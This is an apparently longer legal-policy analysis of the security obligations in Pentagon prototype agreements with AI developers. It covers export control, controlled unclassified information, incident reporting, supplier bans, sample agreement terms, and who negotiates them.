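If a developer received controlled maintenance manuals for a fighter aircraft, it would have to restrict access to the files, because a French engineer on a work visa, for example, could not open them without a license or another authorization. It would also need to track copies in test sets, fine-tuning data and logs. An engineer with a green card could see the manuals, because lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under either set of regulations. That engineer could not get an ordinary security clearance, though, which requires citizenship.

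Part 117 also bars cleared companies from disclosing nonpublic government information to foreign persons except as the contract specifies. If the contract has no terms on such disclosure, the company may not make it at all, so leaving them out makes the duty stricter. However, this rule is in a section on classified programs and might not cover unclassified work.

Export law restricts who may receive technical data but does not set a general cybersecurity standard for a developer's systems. A developer could limit technical manuals to US citizens and still keep them on a poorly protected server.

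### Controlled unclassified information

The federal rule on controlled unclassified information, 32 CFR part 2002, applies to executive branch agencies and "does not apply directly" to organizations outside the executive branch (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). It applies to them indirectly, when an agency includes its requirements in an agreement.

In an ordinary defense contract, clause 252.204-7012 requires the company to protect controlled unclassified information under NIST SP 800-171. A prototype agreement needs its own term to impose that duty. If the parties leave one out, the Pentagon still has to protect the information under 32 CFR part 2002, but that rule doesn't require the company to meet NIST SP 800-171.

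Officials have instructions to close this gap. The *Other Transactions Guide* requires them to follow the Pentagon's internal policy on controlled unclassified information, DoD Instruction 5200.48, and says they "should ensure" compliance with NIST SP 800-171 on the company's internal systems. But these instructions are addressed to the government team. If an agreements officer overlooked them and left the requirements out of the agreement, the company would not breach it by failing to meet them.

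A facility clearance does not by itself require a company to follow the rules on controlled unclassified information. Part 117 puts compliance with those rules outside the industrial security program and refers companies to their contracts. Government inspectors may check how a cleared company handles this information during a security review, but only if a classified contract already contains terms on it and the company has received the assessment criteria.

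New procurement rules would not help much either. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), proposed in January 2025 by the Pentagon and two civilian agencies, would add standard clauses on this information to contracts across the government, along with a standard form listing the protected information in each contract. The agencies said that policies on protecting it must become part of the acquisition process before they apply to contractors. Because these changes would amend the acquisition regulation, they would not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, though an agreements officer could copy the form.

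This is the widest gap in the law because so much military information falls into the category. Other laws fill parts of it. Export controls, for example, would keep the fighter manuals from foreign employees but would not protect personnel files.

### Reporting cyber incidents

Even without the standard clause, an other transaction agreement must require cyber incident reporting if covered defense information is on, or passes through, the company's covered systems, or if the company provides operationally critical support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures* (32 CFR 236.4) requires officials to include this term in every form of agreement that meets either condition, and it explicitly names other transaction agreements.

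The duties, which include preserving evidence and binding subcontractors, closely resemble the reporting half of clause 252.204-7012. The regulation omits the clause's other half, the obligation to secure the systems under NIST SP 800-171. A developer could therefore have to report a theft from a system that it had no specific duty to secure.

It is less clear whether contractors must report if their agreement omits the reporting term. One paragraph of the rule instructs officials to include the term, which suggests that the duty depends on the agreement. But the next paragraph states what "the contractor shall" do, without mentioning any clause. When the Pentagon issued the rule in the Federal Register (2016), it described mandatory reporting as applying to all forms of agreements and as implementing statutory requirements, which supports a duty that applies even without the term.

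In ordinary procurement, courts can read certain missing mandatory clauses into a contract under the Christian doctrine, named after a 1963 case. It would be risky to assume they would do the same for an other transaction agreement, since the main purpose of such agreements is to let the parties negotiate terms.

Weaker terms raise a similar problem. The regulation requires an agreement's reporting terms to be identical to its own, but it also says the agreement prevails where the two conflict, as long as the law allowed the parties to include the conflicting term. A company whose agreement gives it ten days to report could argue that this deadline prevails. The Pentagon could reply that the longer deadline was unlawful because the regulation requires identical terms.

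### Authorization before a system holds Pentagon data

Some security controls do not depend on a company's promises, because a government official, called an authorizing official, must approve the system before it can operate with government data. The official reviews the evidence of the system's security and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can refuse approval even if the developer has complied with every term of its agreement.

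When a company wants to process classified information on its own system, part 117 sets out seven steps:

1. Prepare the organization to manage security risks.
2. Categorize the system by the harm that a failure could cause.
3. Select security controls to match.
4. Implement and document them.
5. Assess whether they work, and certify the result to the government.
6. Obtain the government's authorization.
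7. Monitor the system and report changes.

The company does most of this work, but only the government can take the sixth step. Unless a contract sets other levels, the defaults are moderate protection for confidentiality and low protection for integrity and availability, which puts more weight on preventing leaks than tampering. An agreement for an AI model that supports military decisions might need a higher integrity level, because an altered model could mislead its users without leaking anything.

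On unclassified federal systems, the agency itself must treat controlled unclassified information as needing at least moderate confidentiality and apply federal security controls, including those in NIST SP 800-53, according to the copy of part 2002 on CustomsMobile. A commercial cloud service that holds Pentagon data needs approval at the right impact level.

Authorization, like an impact level, applies to a particular system, not to everything its supplier owns. Company laptops that hold unclassified test data would not need federal authorization, so the protection of that data would depend largely on the agreement.

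### Bans on certain suppliers

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 contains two bans on telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese companies. The difference in their wording matters for other transaction agreements.

Section 889(a)(1)(A) prohibits agencies from acting to "procure or obtain" equipment, systems or services that use the banned technology as an essential component. "Obtain" is broader than "procure", so Reynolds and colleagues accept that this ban arguably covers prototype agreements. If it does, a developer could not deliver the Pentagon a system that relied on a banned component.

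Section 889(a)(1)(B) prohibits agencies from entering into "a contract" with an entity that uses banned telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Banned equipment in a developer's overseas office could therefore make the developer ineligible. The Department of Defense's *Implementation Guidance for Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020) applies this ban to prototype agreements. It requires companies to disclose any use of the equipment when they make an offer. Officials must also include clause FAR 52.204-25 in each new agreement and add it when they extend an older one or move it to a new phase. The guidance does not cover basic research agreements under the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

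Reynolds and colleagues dispute the legal basis for that instruction. They argue that "contract" here means a procurement contract, because Congress placed the ban in the procurement part of the US Code and dealt with grants separately. They also argue that in the heading, "Prohibition on Use or Procurement", "use" refers to the first ban and "procurement" to the second. The heading argument is weak, since the first ban begins with "procure". The placement argument is stronger, but the word "contract" alone can easily include an other transaction agreement, and the memorandum contains no legal analysis to settle the question.

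The dispute has little effect on a company that has signed an agreement containing the clause, because it has promised to comply. The dispute matters more if the clause is missing or if the Pentagon withdraws its memorandum. Traditional defense contractors usually have the same obligation under their other contracts, but a commercial AI developer may not, so it has more to gain from the narrower interpretation.

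The *Other Transactions Guide* also requires compliance with federal bans on Kaspersky software and TikTok. These laws cover technology the government uses, so they apply whether or not an agreement is a procurement contract. For national security systems, the guide tells officials to preserve their ability to exclude suppliers on a restricted list. An agreements officer would be wise to write that power into the agreement.

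### Fixed, negotiated and disputed duties

| Duty | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the industrial security rules, including clearances, foreign ownership review and insider-threat duties | The work requires access to classified information | Fixed |
| Keep controlled technical data from foreign persons without authorization | The company holds export-controlled data | Fixed |
| Get government authorization for a company system | The system will process classified information | Fixed |
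| Apply federal security controls to government systems | The system holds controlled unclassified information | Fixed, but the duty is the agency's |
| Keep banned Chinese telecommunications technology out of what the Pentagon obtains | The technology is an essential component | Probably fixed, from the words "procure or obtain" |
| Protect controlled unclassified information under NIST SP 800-171 | The information is on the company's own system | Depends on the text |
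| Apply basic safeguards to other nonpublic government information | The company holds such information | Depends on the text |
| Report cyber incidents | Covered defense information is on a company system, or the company provides operationally critical support | Officials must include the duty, but its force without a term is unsettled |
| Avoid banned Chinese telecommunications technology throughout the company | The company seeks a prototype agreement | Required by Pentagon policy, but disputed as a matter of statute |

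## What security terms do these agreements usually contain?

Prototype agreements outside frontier AI usually share a core of security terms. A company that will hold controlled unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It must also comply with export law, avoid banned Chinese telecommunications equipment and, for classified work, follow the industrial security rules. The agreements differ much more on background checks, publication and transfers of the technology to foreign firms.

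### The documents compared

The Pentagon's buying offices use different templates. The comparison below draws on public examples from three sources, chosen for their different origins:

- **DARPA:** DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025) is a blank model with alternative paragraphs for officials to choose from. DARPA's *Other Transaction for Prototypes* is an undated model for companies preparing proposals, which may suggest edits to it.
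- **An Army medical consortium:** MTEC's *Base Agreement* (2025) contains the standard terms for members of the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium, which develops treatments and medical equipment for the armed forces.
- **A defense industry consortium:** NioCorp's *Defense Industrial Base Consortium (DIBC) Base Agreement* (2025) is a signed agreement that covers both research and prototypes. Elk Creek Resources, a subsidiary of the mining company NioCorp, signed it on July 22, 2025, and NioCorp filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission that November.

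The sample is not representative. The DARPA and MTEC documents are opening offers, and a company with enough bargaining power might negotiate different terms. Listed companies generally file only the agreements that matter to their investors. Advanced Technology International manages both consortia, so their agreements are not fully independent. The sample includes no agreements from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), although a DIU solicitation confirms that it uses prototype agreements under section 4022.

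In both consortia, the management firm has an agreement with the government and signs a base agreement with each member. When the government selects a member's proposal, the firm issues a separate project award. The base agreement therefore sets only default terms, which the project award can add to.

| Term | DARPA models | MTEC | NioCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standard | NIST SP 800-171, with tailoring allowed | No dedicated article | NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 |
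| Cyber incident report | Within 72 hours, to DARPA | No dedicated article | Within 72 hours |
| Personnel | Notice before a change of key staff (2025 model only) | Clearances for classified projects, and a ban on certain foreign talent programs | Clearances for classified projects, a basic background investigation and yearly training |
| Marking and storage | Legend on delivered data | Distribution statement on final reports | Marking of controlled information, encrypted e-mail and limits on where some data may be |
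| Publication | Prior approval, except for fundamental research | Generally allowed, with notice in some cases | Government security review first |
| Foreign access to the technology | Notice and consent, until five years after the agreement ends | Export law | Export law |
| Flow-down to subcontractors | Cyber and foreign access terms, at every tier | Export and publication terms, at every tier | Operations security terms where applicable |
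| Chinese telecommunications ban | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Three ways to write a security term

An agreement can cite a standard security clause, include a rewritten version, or leave the subject to a project document such as a statement of work. Most of these agreements use all three methods.

MTEC's telecommunications article, for example, cites the standard clause, FAR 52.204-25, and incorporates it into the agreement. The article reproduces the clause's August 2020 text in full and adds one sentence explaining that "Contractor" means the company with the project award. A company with other government contracts will recognize the clause and can apply the procedures it already has.

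Rewriting a clause gives the parties more freedom. DARPA reduces the long cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to a few paragraphs without naming it, so a reader has to know the original to see what is missing. The defense manufacturer Textron Systems publishes adapted clauses that are easier to check. In its *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, the heading of the term on disclosing information includes the note "Tailored from DFARS 252.204-7000".

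NioCorp's agreement uses the third method. If a member runs a non-cloud IT system for the government, the system must meet requirements "specified elsewhere in a resulting PSA", meaning the project award. This lets officials fit the requirements to the work, but if nobody writes them, the member has no standard to meet.

An agreement's order of precedence decides which document applies when two conflict. Under DARPA's model agreement, the articles prevail over the attachments, so a weaker security requirement in the task description would not override the cyber article. MTEC's project awards and statements of work, by contrast, prevail over its base agreement, so a single sentence in a project document could relax a default security term.

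A software supplier's own license may also apply. NioCorp's agreement provides for attaching the license to the project award. The award takes priority if the two conflict, and the agreement deletes certain license terms, including those on termination and automatic renewal. An AI developer's standard terms of service could become part of a prototype agreement in the same way.

Adapted and copied terms can also contain errors or go out of date:

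- DARPA's telecommunications article changes "Contractor" to "Performer" in some sentences but not others. It also tells the company to report to a contracting officer, although these agreements have an agreements officer.
- MTEC refers to the old industrial security manual, DoD 5220.22-M, which 32 CFR part 117 has replaced. The agreement also covers revisions to the manual, which probably solves the problem.
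- NioCorp's agreement defines a prototype project by its relevance to "military personnel", wording that Congress broadened in 2022. Its reference for marking controlled information combines the number of one Pentagon document with the title of another.

None of these mistakes would be likely to free a company from its duties, but they could complicate a dispute.

### The Perpetua agreement

The mining company Perpetua Resources has also filed an agreement with a rewritten cyber clause. This agreement is almost certainly a technology investment agreement, not a prototype agreement. The Pentagon uses technology investment agreements to support research or industrial capacity, often with the company sharing the cost.

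Perpetua has received both kinds of award, so they are easy to confuse. In its quarterly report for April to June 2024, Perpetua Resources (2024) described a technology investment agreement under Title III of the Defense Production Act, a law for strengthening defense supply chains. The Pentagon first awarded up to $24.8 million in December 2022 and raised the total to $59.2 million on May 2, 2024. The money pays for environmental and engineering studies at a proposed gold and antimony mine in Idaho.

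Perpetua Resources separately announced an award of up to $15.5 million under the Pentagon's prototype authority, to show that it could make antimony trisulfide for munitions from the mine's ore. The U.S. Army also describes an ordnance consortium project, now worth $27.1 million, and a Defense Production Act project.

Perpetua filed the agreement with the same quarterly report that described the May 2024 change to its technology investment agreement. The wording is also consistent with that type of agreement. It calls the company a "recipient", as does AFRL's *Technology Investment Agreement* (2025), a sample from the Air Force Research Laboratory for awards under the same part of the Defense Production Act. The sample also has an article on safeguarding covered defense information. It follows the Pentagon's grant and agreement regulations, which DARPA's prototype models do not include in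 their order of precedence.

Perpetua's cyber clause changes the vocabulary throughout, so a "covered contractor information system" becomes a "covered recipient information system". The clause otherwise stays close to DFARS 252.204-7012, keeping the two-part definition of covered defense information and the 72-hour reporting deadline.

One part of the clause uses all three drafting methods. The drafters rewrote the general duty to provide adequate security. For cloud services, they cited the standard cloud clause, DFARS 252.239-7010. For any other IT system the company runs on the government's behalf, they left the requirements to other sections of the agreement.

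Perpetua's agreement applies only the "security requirements" of the cloud clause, and a company could argue that these do not include the clause's limit on using government data for other purposes. An ordinary contract for cloud services avoids this argument because it includes the clause itself.

### Cybersecurity and incident reporting

DARPA's cyber article is looser than the standard clause in some respects and stricter in others.

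| Subject | Standard clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | DARPA's article |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from NIST SP 800-171 | The Pentagon's chief information officer must approve them | The company may tailor the standard to use equivalent measures, and the article names no approver |
| Outside cloud providers | Must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate | No specific standard |
| What counts as an incident | Harmful or potentially harmful actions through a computer network | The same, plus any suspected loss or compromise of covered defense information on company systems |
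| Who receives the report | The Pentagon, through its website | DARPA |
| After the report | Preserve evidence for 90 days and give more information if asked | The same, plus rapidly adopt the security measures that DARPA recommends |

After a breach, DARPA could recommend changes well beyond what NIST SP 800-171 requires, and the developer would have to adopt them. The article sets no limit on their cost.

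The lack of a cloud standard is a weakness for AI work, because developers often rent computing power from other companies. The article defines a "covered contractor information system" to include systems that others operate for the developer. But the duties it imposes apply to "the performer's information systems", which might not include a rented cloud.

DARPA's article could also cause confusion about which revision of NIST SP 800-171 applies. It requires the version in effect when the agency invites proposals, unless the agreements officer authorizes another. Since 2024 that could mean Revision 3, because the Pentagon memorandum that keeps companies on Revision 2 modifies the rules for procurement contracts, not prototype agreements. An agreements officer can avoid the problem by naming Revision 2.

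It is also doubtful that the reporting terms satisfy 32 CFR 236.4, which requires an agreement's terms to be identical to those in the regulation. DARPA's terms are much shorter and require the company to report to a different recipient. DARPA may then tell the company what further reports to make, so the company could still have to report through the Pentagon's website.

DARPA's 2025 model agreement lets officials turn off the cyber article if they expect only fundamental research, whose results researchers normally publish, or if they expect no controlled unclassified information. Its duties apply again if the research scope changes and the company has to handle such information.

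This condition suits a laboratory project better than an AI assistant. If DARPA tested a chatbot on public documents, officials could reasonably decide that the article does not apply. But a user could later paste a controlled document into the chatbot without changing the scope of the research. It would then be unclear whether the company had to protect the document under NIST SP 800-171.

Another paragraph in the 2025 model, for projects with a university subcontractor but no controlled information, contradicts itself. It begins by applying the article because the parties expect to handle controlled information, but ends by stating that DARPA does not expect them to.

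NioCorp's agreement follows the standard clause much more closely. It keeps the FedRAMP Moderate requirement for outside cloud providers, and the Pentagon's chief information officer still decides on requests to depart from NIST SP 800-171.

However, the agreement is weaker because it sets no deadline for security compliance. Members must implement NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 "as soon as practical". The standard clause used the same phrase but added a deadline of December 31, 2017. Without one, a member with an incomplete security program could argue that it is still complying.

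NioCorp's agreement also spells out the cloud requirements instead of citing the cloud clause. Its cyber article repeats the clause's rules on security and data location but omits the clause's limit on how the company may use the data. Any such limit would have to come from another part of the agreement or from the project award.

The MTEC agreement has no separate article on cybersecurity, although it has articles on export controls, telecommunications equipment and foreign talent programs. MTEC's members may well handle controlled information, such as medical records from military patients. In those cases, a cybersecurity term would most naturally go in the project award.

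### Personnel

NioCorp's agreement has the strictest personnel terms. Employees must have the clearances specified for their work in each project's classification form (DD Form 254). Employees and subcontractor staff must take security training every year, and the company must send the government a certificate for each person within 14 days after everyone has finished. Anyone who needs to enter a military site must also pass checks against a criminal records index and the terrorist screening database.

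For unclassified work, all personnel with access to "unclassified information systems, including e-mail" also need a favorable result from a Tier 1 investigation, the most basic federal background investigation. The requirement does not specify whose systems it covers. Few employees would need the check if it covers only government systems, but almost all would if it covers the company's own e-mail. The narrower interpretation seems more likely, but a developer with thousands of employees would want the agreement to state it.

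MTEC sets most personnel security requirements project by project. If a project requires access to classified information, the management firm attaches a DD Form 254 and adds a term "similar to FAR 52.204-2", the standard clause on classified work. The company also needs the agreements officer's approval to replace the principal investigator, who is responsible for the research.

The consortium bars awards for proposals that involve participants in malign foreign talent recruitment programs. Countries of concern or listed institutions sponsor these programs, which pay researchers for acts such as transferring technology without permission or hiding their foreign ties. A company must certify each year that the people the rule covers know about it and comply. If the company finds a participant, it must give the agreements officer the person's name and position within one business day.

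The main text of DARPA's 2025 model does not require background checks. Its personnel article requires the company to give written notice before changing a principal investigator or program manager, and DARPA may judge whether the replacement is qualified. This protects the quality of the project more than its security. The undated model has no such article.

### Marking, storage and publication

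NioCorp's agreement has the most detailed rules for everyday handling of information. The company must mark and safeguard controlled unclassified information, and its employees may not store or send it on personal devices or through personal e-mail. They must encrypt any work e-mail that contains it or use the Pentagon's secure file exchange.

The company must also run an operations security program, which aims to stop adversaries from learning about sensitive work by combining small pieces of information. At a minimum, the company must make someone responsible for the program, train employees and review the program every year.

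DARPA requires delivered data to carry a legend that refers readers to the agreement for restrictions on using, copying or disclosing the data, so the legend mainly protects the two sides' rights in the work. Before the company first distributes a technical report, DARPA also decides which distribution statement the report needs to specify who may receive it.

The agreements differ most on publication. Under the DARPA models, a company may not publish information developed under the agreement without written approval, unless the project is fundamental research. MTEC, by contrast, gives members a general right to publish. A member must give 90 days' notice of a publication that might reveal someone else's proprietary information or a patentable invention, and 45 days' notice of a presentation to an outside organization. The distribution statement can restrict disclosure for unclassified projects,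 and classified projects follow the industrial security documents.

DARPA's publication article requires the company to submit press releases, papers and presentations for review, but exempts releases about the open sourcing, licensing or sale of its products. A separate paragraph still bans the publication of information developed under the agreement. If a developer relied on the exemption to publish the weights of a model it had fine-tuned with DARPA's money, DARPA could object under the ban.

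### Foreign access to the technology

All three sources require compliance with export law, but only DARPA's models add a separate approval process. Under DARPA's article, a company that wants to transfer technology developed under the agreement to a foreign firm or institution must:

1. Give DARPA written notice at least 60 days before the proposed transfer, describing the technology and the general terms.
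2. Wait for an answer, which the agreements officer should give within 30 days.
3. Work with DARPA on alternatives if the agency sees a risk to national security.
4. Use the agreement's dispute procedure if DARPA refuses or has not decided after 60 days. The company may not make the transfer in the meantime.

These duties continue for five years after the agreement ends. A company that makes a transfer without approval must repay what DARPA spent developing the technology. The government also receives a permanent license to use it for any purpose.

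A sale of the whole company counts as a transfer, but sales of products and their accompanying software licenses do not. An AI developer could therefore probably sell foreign customers ordinary access to a model it had improved under the agreement, but it would need approval to license the underlying method to a foreign laboratory. The article does not cover minority investments, so a foreign fund could apparently buy a small stake without DARPA's consent.

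GE Aerospace's published supplier terms include a stricter version. The period is also five years, but the government agency has an "absolute right" to refuse any discussions or agreements with foreign entities about the prototype or product. DARPA's article, by contrast, requires the agency to look for an alternative that gives the company similar benefits.

The consortium agreements are more open. The "Foreign Access to Technology" article in NioCorp's agreement only requires compliance with export law. MTEC encourages foreign organizations to join, but only members with an active certification under a joint US-Canadian program may receive export-controlled information. The government must state in each solicitation and award whether national security restrictions apply to the technology.

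### Subcontractors

DARPA extends its cyber article to every subcontract for work under the agreement, at every tier. The standard clause covers fewer subcontracts. A data-labeling firm that handled only public text would therefore be subject to the article under DARPA's model agreement, but would not be subject to the clause under an ordinary contract. The article would require little of the firm in practice, because the duties concern controlled information.

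The foreign access article covers fewer subcontracts, because it applies only to those for experimental, developmental or research work. A cloud provider that only rents out computing power might not have the article in its subcontract.

MTEC passes its export and publication articles down to every tier and makes the government a "third party in interest" in those terms, probably so that the government can enforce them against subcontractors with which it has no direct agreement. In NioCorp's agreement, the member is responsible for making its subcontractors follow the operations security requirements.

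The telecommunications clause bars subcontractors from supplying banned Chinese equipment for the project, but it does not pass on the ban on using such equipment elsewhere in their business. The clause also sets a shorter reporting deadline than the cyber terms. A company that discovers banned equipment during the work must report it within one business day and provide further details within another ten.

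### Terms that are often missing

DARPA's articles contain no general citizenship requirement, and the consortium agreements mostly deal with nationality through clearances and export law. Foreign employees who do not need export-controlled data can therefore work on many unclassified prototype projects. An agency that wanted only US citizens to work on an AI model would have to add that requirement.

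Rules on returning or deleting unclassified government information are also uncommon. NioCorp's agreement requires members to return government property, but its data disposal rule protects the company by requiring the government to dispose of the company's earlier confidential data as the company asks. The articles in DARPA's models do not require the company to delete controlled information when the project ends. They do require it to keep some technical data for three years, in case the government needs the data to put an invention into use.

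DARPA's articles also do not restrict how a company uses government data internally. The ban on publication allows information to circulate "within and between the Performer and any subcontractors". A developer that trained its next commercial model on an agency's test data would not clearly breach that ban unless the model later revealed the data to outsiders. To prevent such training, the agreements officer would need to add a limit on use like the one in the standard cloud clause.

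## Who decides the security terms?

An agreements officer negotiates and signs each prototype agreement, but others settle many of its security terms before negotiations start. The program office chooses the data the project will use. Separate officials decide whether a computer system may hold that data and whether a company may see classified material. The company can negotiate most of the remaining terms and can refuse data if it dislikes the conditions attached.

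### One term from need to signature

Suppose an Army maintenance office wants to test whether a commercial AI model can answer mechanics' questions. The technical manuals are controlled unclassified information, and the developer wants to copy them to its own servers to fine-tune the model. The agreement then needs a term requiring the developer to protect those servers under NIST SP 800-171.

The process begins with the maintenance office, which acts as the program office. Its staff know what the manuals contain, but the agreements officer may not. The *Other Transactions Guide*, the July 2023 handbook from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, encourages teams to keep their requirements light so that they do not exclude commercial technology. One of its case studies is the Global Hawk drone, developed under the Pentagon's first prototype agreement.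 DARPA described the performance it wanted in two pages, set a price limit of $10 million per aircraft and left the engineering to industry. But a manual's sensitivity is not an engineering choice, and if the maintenance office leaves it out of the description, the omission may go unnoticed later in the process.

Companies then compete for the work. The 2023 guide encourages officials to list the laws and terms they already know will apply, but officials can add more later and can invite companies to propose their own. In a commercial solutions opening, companies first submit a short paper or slides, which officials judge on relevance, technical merit, business viability and innovativeness. Those selected give a pitch with more detail on cost, schedule and data rights before submitting full proposals for negotiation. Security is not a listed subject in either of these first two stages, so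 the Army could choose its preferred developer before anyone mentions NIST SP 800-171. If the developer then refused to accept that standard, the Army would lose time.

The agreements officer now has to get the developer to accept the term. The developer might offer equivalent measures from a commercial security standard, ask for six months to close gaps, or suggest leaving the manuals on an Army system. A lawyer can advise on whether each response is lawful, but only a security specialist can judge the risk. The guide recommends consulting a security specialist about security requirements and how they pass to subcontractors. Yet its list of experts who should join the team early includes lawyers, budget officials, pricing staff and small business representatives, but no security staff.

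If the developer wants to keep the manuals in a commercial cloud, the cloud service also needs approval at the right impact level. If the agreement is expected to cost more than $100 million but no more than $500 million, the head of the contracting activity must also make two written findings, neither of which concerns data protection. Larger agreements go to a more senior official and must meet a stricter test. The agreements officer can then sign, within the limits of a written appointment called a warrant.

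The term may need to change after signature, for example if the Army adds personnel records to the test. The guide suggests that officials consider reserving a right to change terms without the developer's consent and settle beforehand whether the developer gets paid for such changes. Without that right, the Army would have to persuade the developer to accept stricter security mid-project. It could withhold the new records until the developer agreed, but it could not easily do anything about the manuals already on the developer's servers.

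### What each party controls

| Party | What it decides | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Program office | The purpose of the project and the data it will use | Whether a company or system is fit to receive classified data |
| Agreements officer | The wording of negotiated terms, and whether to sign | Exemptions from security law |
| Authorizing official | Whether a particular system may operate with government data | How the company secures its other systems |
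| Defense Information Systems Agency | How the impact level scale for cloud services works | Which data a project needs |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Questions about a company's facility clearance and its compliance with the industrial security rules | Whether a project needs classified information |
| Consortium manager, if there is one | How it administers awards and passes on terms to members | How much protection government data needs |
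| Company | Whether to accept the terms, and which systems and staff to use | Which laws apply to the data it accepts |

The agreements officer has more discretion than anyone else in the table. The military departments and defense agencies appoint their own officers and decide which courses they must take. The officers need not be contracting officers unless their organization requires it. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, offers a credential in other transactions that covers tailoring an agreement to the requirement and reducing risk. The guide describes the ideal officer as someone with enough business sense and judgment to work without much structure. This description suits a negotiator but does not include knowledge of computer security.

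A consortium puts another organization between the officer and the company that does the work. The Pentagon may not be a party to the consortium, and for federal reporting purposes an award from the consortium's manager to a member is not an other transaction. The government's security requirements therefore have to pass through the manager's agreements. The guide requires the rules on handling controlled and restricted information to reach everyone who receives the data, including the management firm. Under the guide, officers should also identify functions that a manager should not perform because they belong to the government, which would seem to include deciding how much protection military data needs.

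In practice, the manager exerts its influence through its standard terms. A consortium may have hundreds of members under the same base agreement, so anything the agreement omits is missing from every project unless the project award adds it. The base agreement used by the medical consortium MTEC, for example, has no article on cybersecurity, which officials could easily miss if they assume the base agreement covers it.

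### Which terms are open to bargaining

The type of data determines some security duties. If the Army's manuals were secret, the developer would need a facility clearance, and the agreements officer could not waive this requirement. Export law would limit which employees could open the manuals. A company that will not accept these conditions can work only on Pentagon projects, or parts of projects, that do not involve such information.

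Other terms apply only if the parties write them into the agreement. They include background checks for unclassified work, approval of publications, limits on transferring the technology abroad, and limits on training commercial models with government data. The parties can also make these terms stricter than those in an ordinary contract.

Controlled unclassified information falls in between. No general law requires a company to protect it under NIST SP 800-171, so the requirement is technically negotiable. But an officer who gave up all protection would be disregarding the department's own instructions. A developer therefore has a much better chance of negotiating how it protects the manuals than whether it does.

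The developer can also avoid the question by keeping the data off its systems. If it installed its model in a cloud environment that the government had already authorized, the manuals could stay there and the developer's servers would need no special protection. This would suit a company that sells a finished model. It would be harder for one that needs to study the model's mistakes, because its engineers could do that work only inside the government's environment.

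Each side's bargaining power depends on its alternatives. The guide notes that competition gives the government leverage, so the best time to insist on a security term is while several companies still want the award. A large AI developer with plenty of commercial customers can turn down a small pilot, but access to classified networks and the prospect of production work without another competition give it reasons to stay.

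### The official guidance, old and new

The 2023 guide's short list of security topics covers classified and controlled information, bans on certain suppliers, and the duty to pass handling rules to subcontractors. It omits cyber incident reporting, cloud services, background checks and what a company may do with government data. A separate regulation requires the reporting term, but an officer who followed the guide exactly would still have to think of the other subjects independently.

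The guide also advises officers not to "merely copy" earlier agreements, templates or models. This advice makes sense for prices and milestones, which differ between projects, but is weaker for security terms. A tested security clause may be better than a new one, and a small change in wording can accidentally remove a deadline or a limit on data use.

On October 14, 2026, the Pentagon issued a new online guide to prototype agreements, which keeps much of the 2023 text. *DoW Issues New Online Guide to Prototype Other Transactions*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists changes to eligibility, modifications, pricing, payment and follow-on production. It lists none to security, so the 2023 advice on security is probably still a fair account of what officials have been told to do.

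Some of the changes affect security indirectly. The department's policy is now to "prefer use of OTs over other acquisition instruments" whenever a project meets the criteria, so more work will depend on negotiated terms. For prototype agreements, the guide also drops the procurement rule that a change must stay within the general scope of the original contract, and the size of the first award does not limit later changes. A small trial on public documents could therefore grow into a large project with sensitive data under the same agreement, and the security terms would stay the same unless someone reopened them.

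The new guide is internal, but the Pentagon has invited industry to consult it, and Wiley's alert notes that companies can cite it in negotiations. Under the guide, officials should rely on a company's existing records and controls instead of imposing accounting and business systems that only the government uses. This instruction covers financial management, but a developer would probably argue that officials should rely on its existing security program too.

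### The unfinished revision of 32 CFR part 3

Security terms would be firmer in a regulation than in a guide. The Pentagon's regulation on prototype agreements, part 3 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from the early 2000s. On September 4, 2024, the Department of Defense proposed to update it. The proposal, *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), would bring the regulation into line with section 4022, which Congress has amended many times. Among other changes, it would remove the restriction to projects relevant to weapons, which would end the legal doubt over agreements for office software.

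None of the proposal's 13 sections is about security. They cover matters such as purpose, eligibility, cost sharing, access to records, approvals, competition, production and procurement ethics. The department considered adding best practices for officials but decided against it because its internal guide already contained them. That left the security advice in the guide, which the department says lacks the force of law and imposes no requirements on companies.

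The Department of Defense acknowledged that more freedom in negotiation "raises the potential of risks on oversight". It considered the risk manageable because congressional auditors can see a company's records under agreements above $5 million, and Pentagon auditors can see them under agreements that pay according to costs. This access helps protect public money, but it does not make companies secure their servers, and Pentagon auditors do not have it under fixed-price agreements.

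The Pentagon's own audit access is also hard to rely on, because the right comes from part 3 and not from the statute, and officials can't be counted on to apply a regulation they don't know about. Elsewhere in the same document, the department reports that "few DoD practitioners" who use these agreements know that part 3 exists. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from the office in charge of the policy.

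Comments on the proposal closed in November 2024. The next month, Congress lowered the rank of the official who approves agreements between $100 million and $500 million, so the proposed text on approvals was out of date before the department could finish it. On July 16, 2026, the eCFR's *Background* (2002), a section of part 3 in the government's online code, still had its 2002 wording and cited a section of the US Code that Congress had since renumbered.

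The department's regulatory agenda, published on August 14, 2026, gave an expected date for final action on the rule that had already passed, July 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Department of War Unveils Regulatory Priorities* (2026), a training company's summary. The rule is also not among the fiscal 2026 priorities in the Department of War's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*.

Two security rules do appear there. One would move CMMC from Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 to Revision 3, and the other would amend the industrial security rules. A company doing classified work under a prototype agreement must follow the industrial security rules whatever the agreement contains, so the amended version would apply to it too. The CMMC amendment would affect only a company whose agreement required a CMMC level.

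### Does CMMC apply to prototype agreements?

Since the early days of CMMC, the Pentagon has intended the certification program to cover other transactions. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's chief information security officer for acquisition, said in an April 2020 webinar that it would, according to Nextgov's *Cyber and other transaction agreements*. Her reason was that these agreements are outside the acquisition regulation and often go to small businesses, which can be the most vulnerable to attack.

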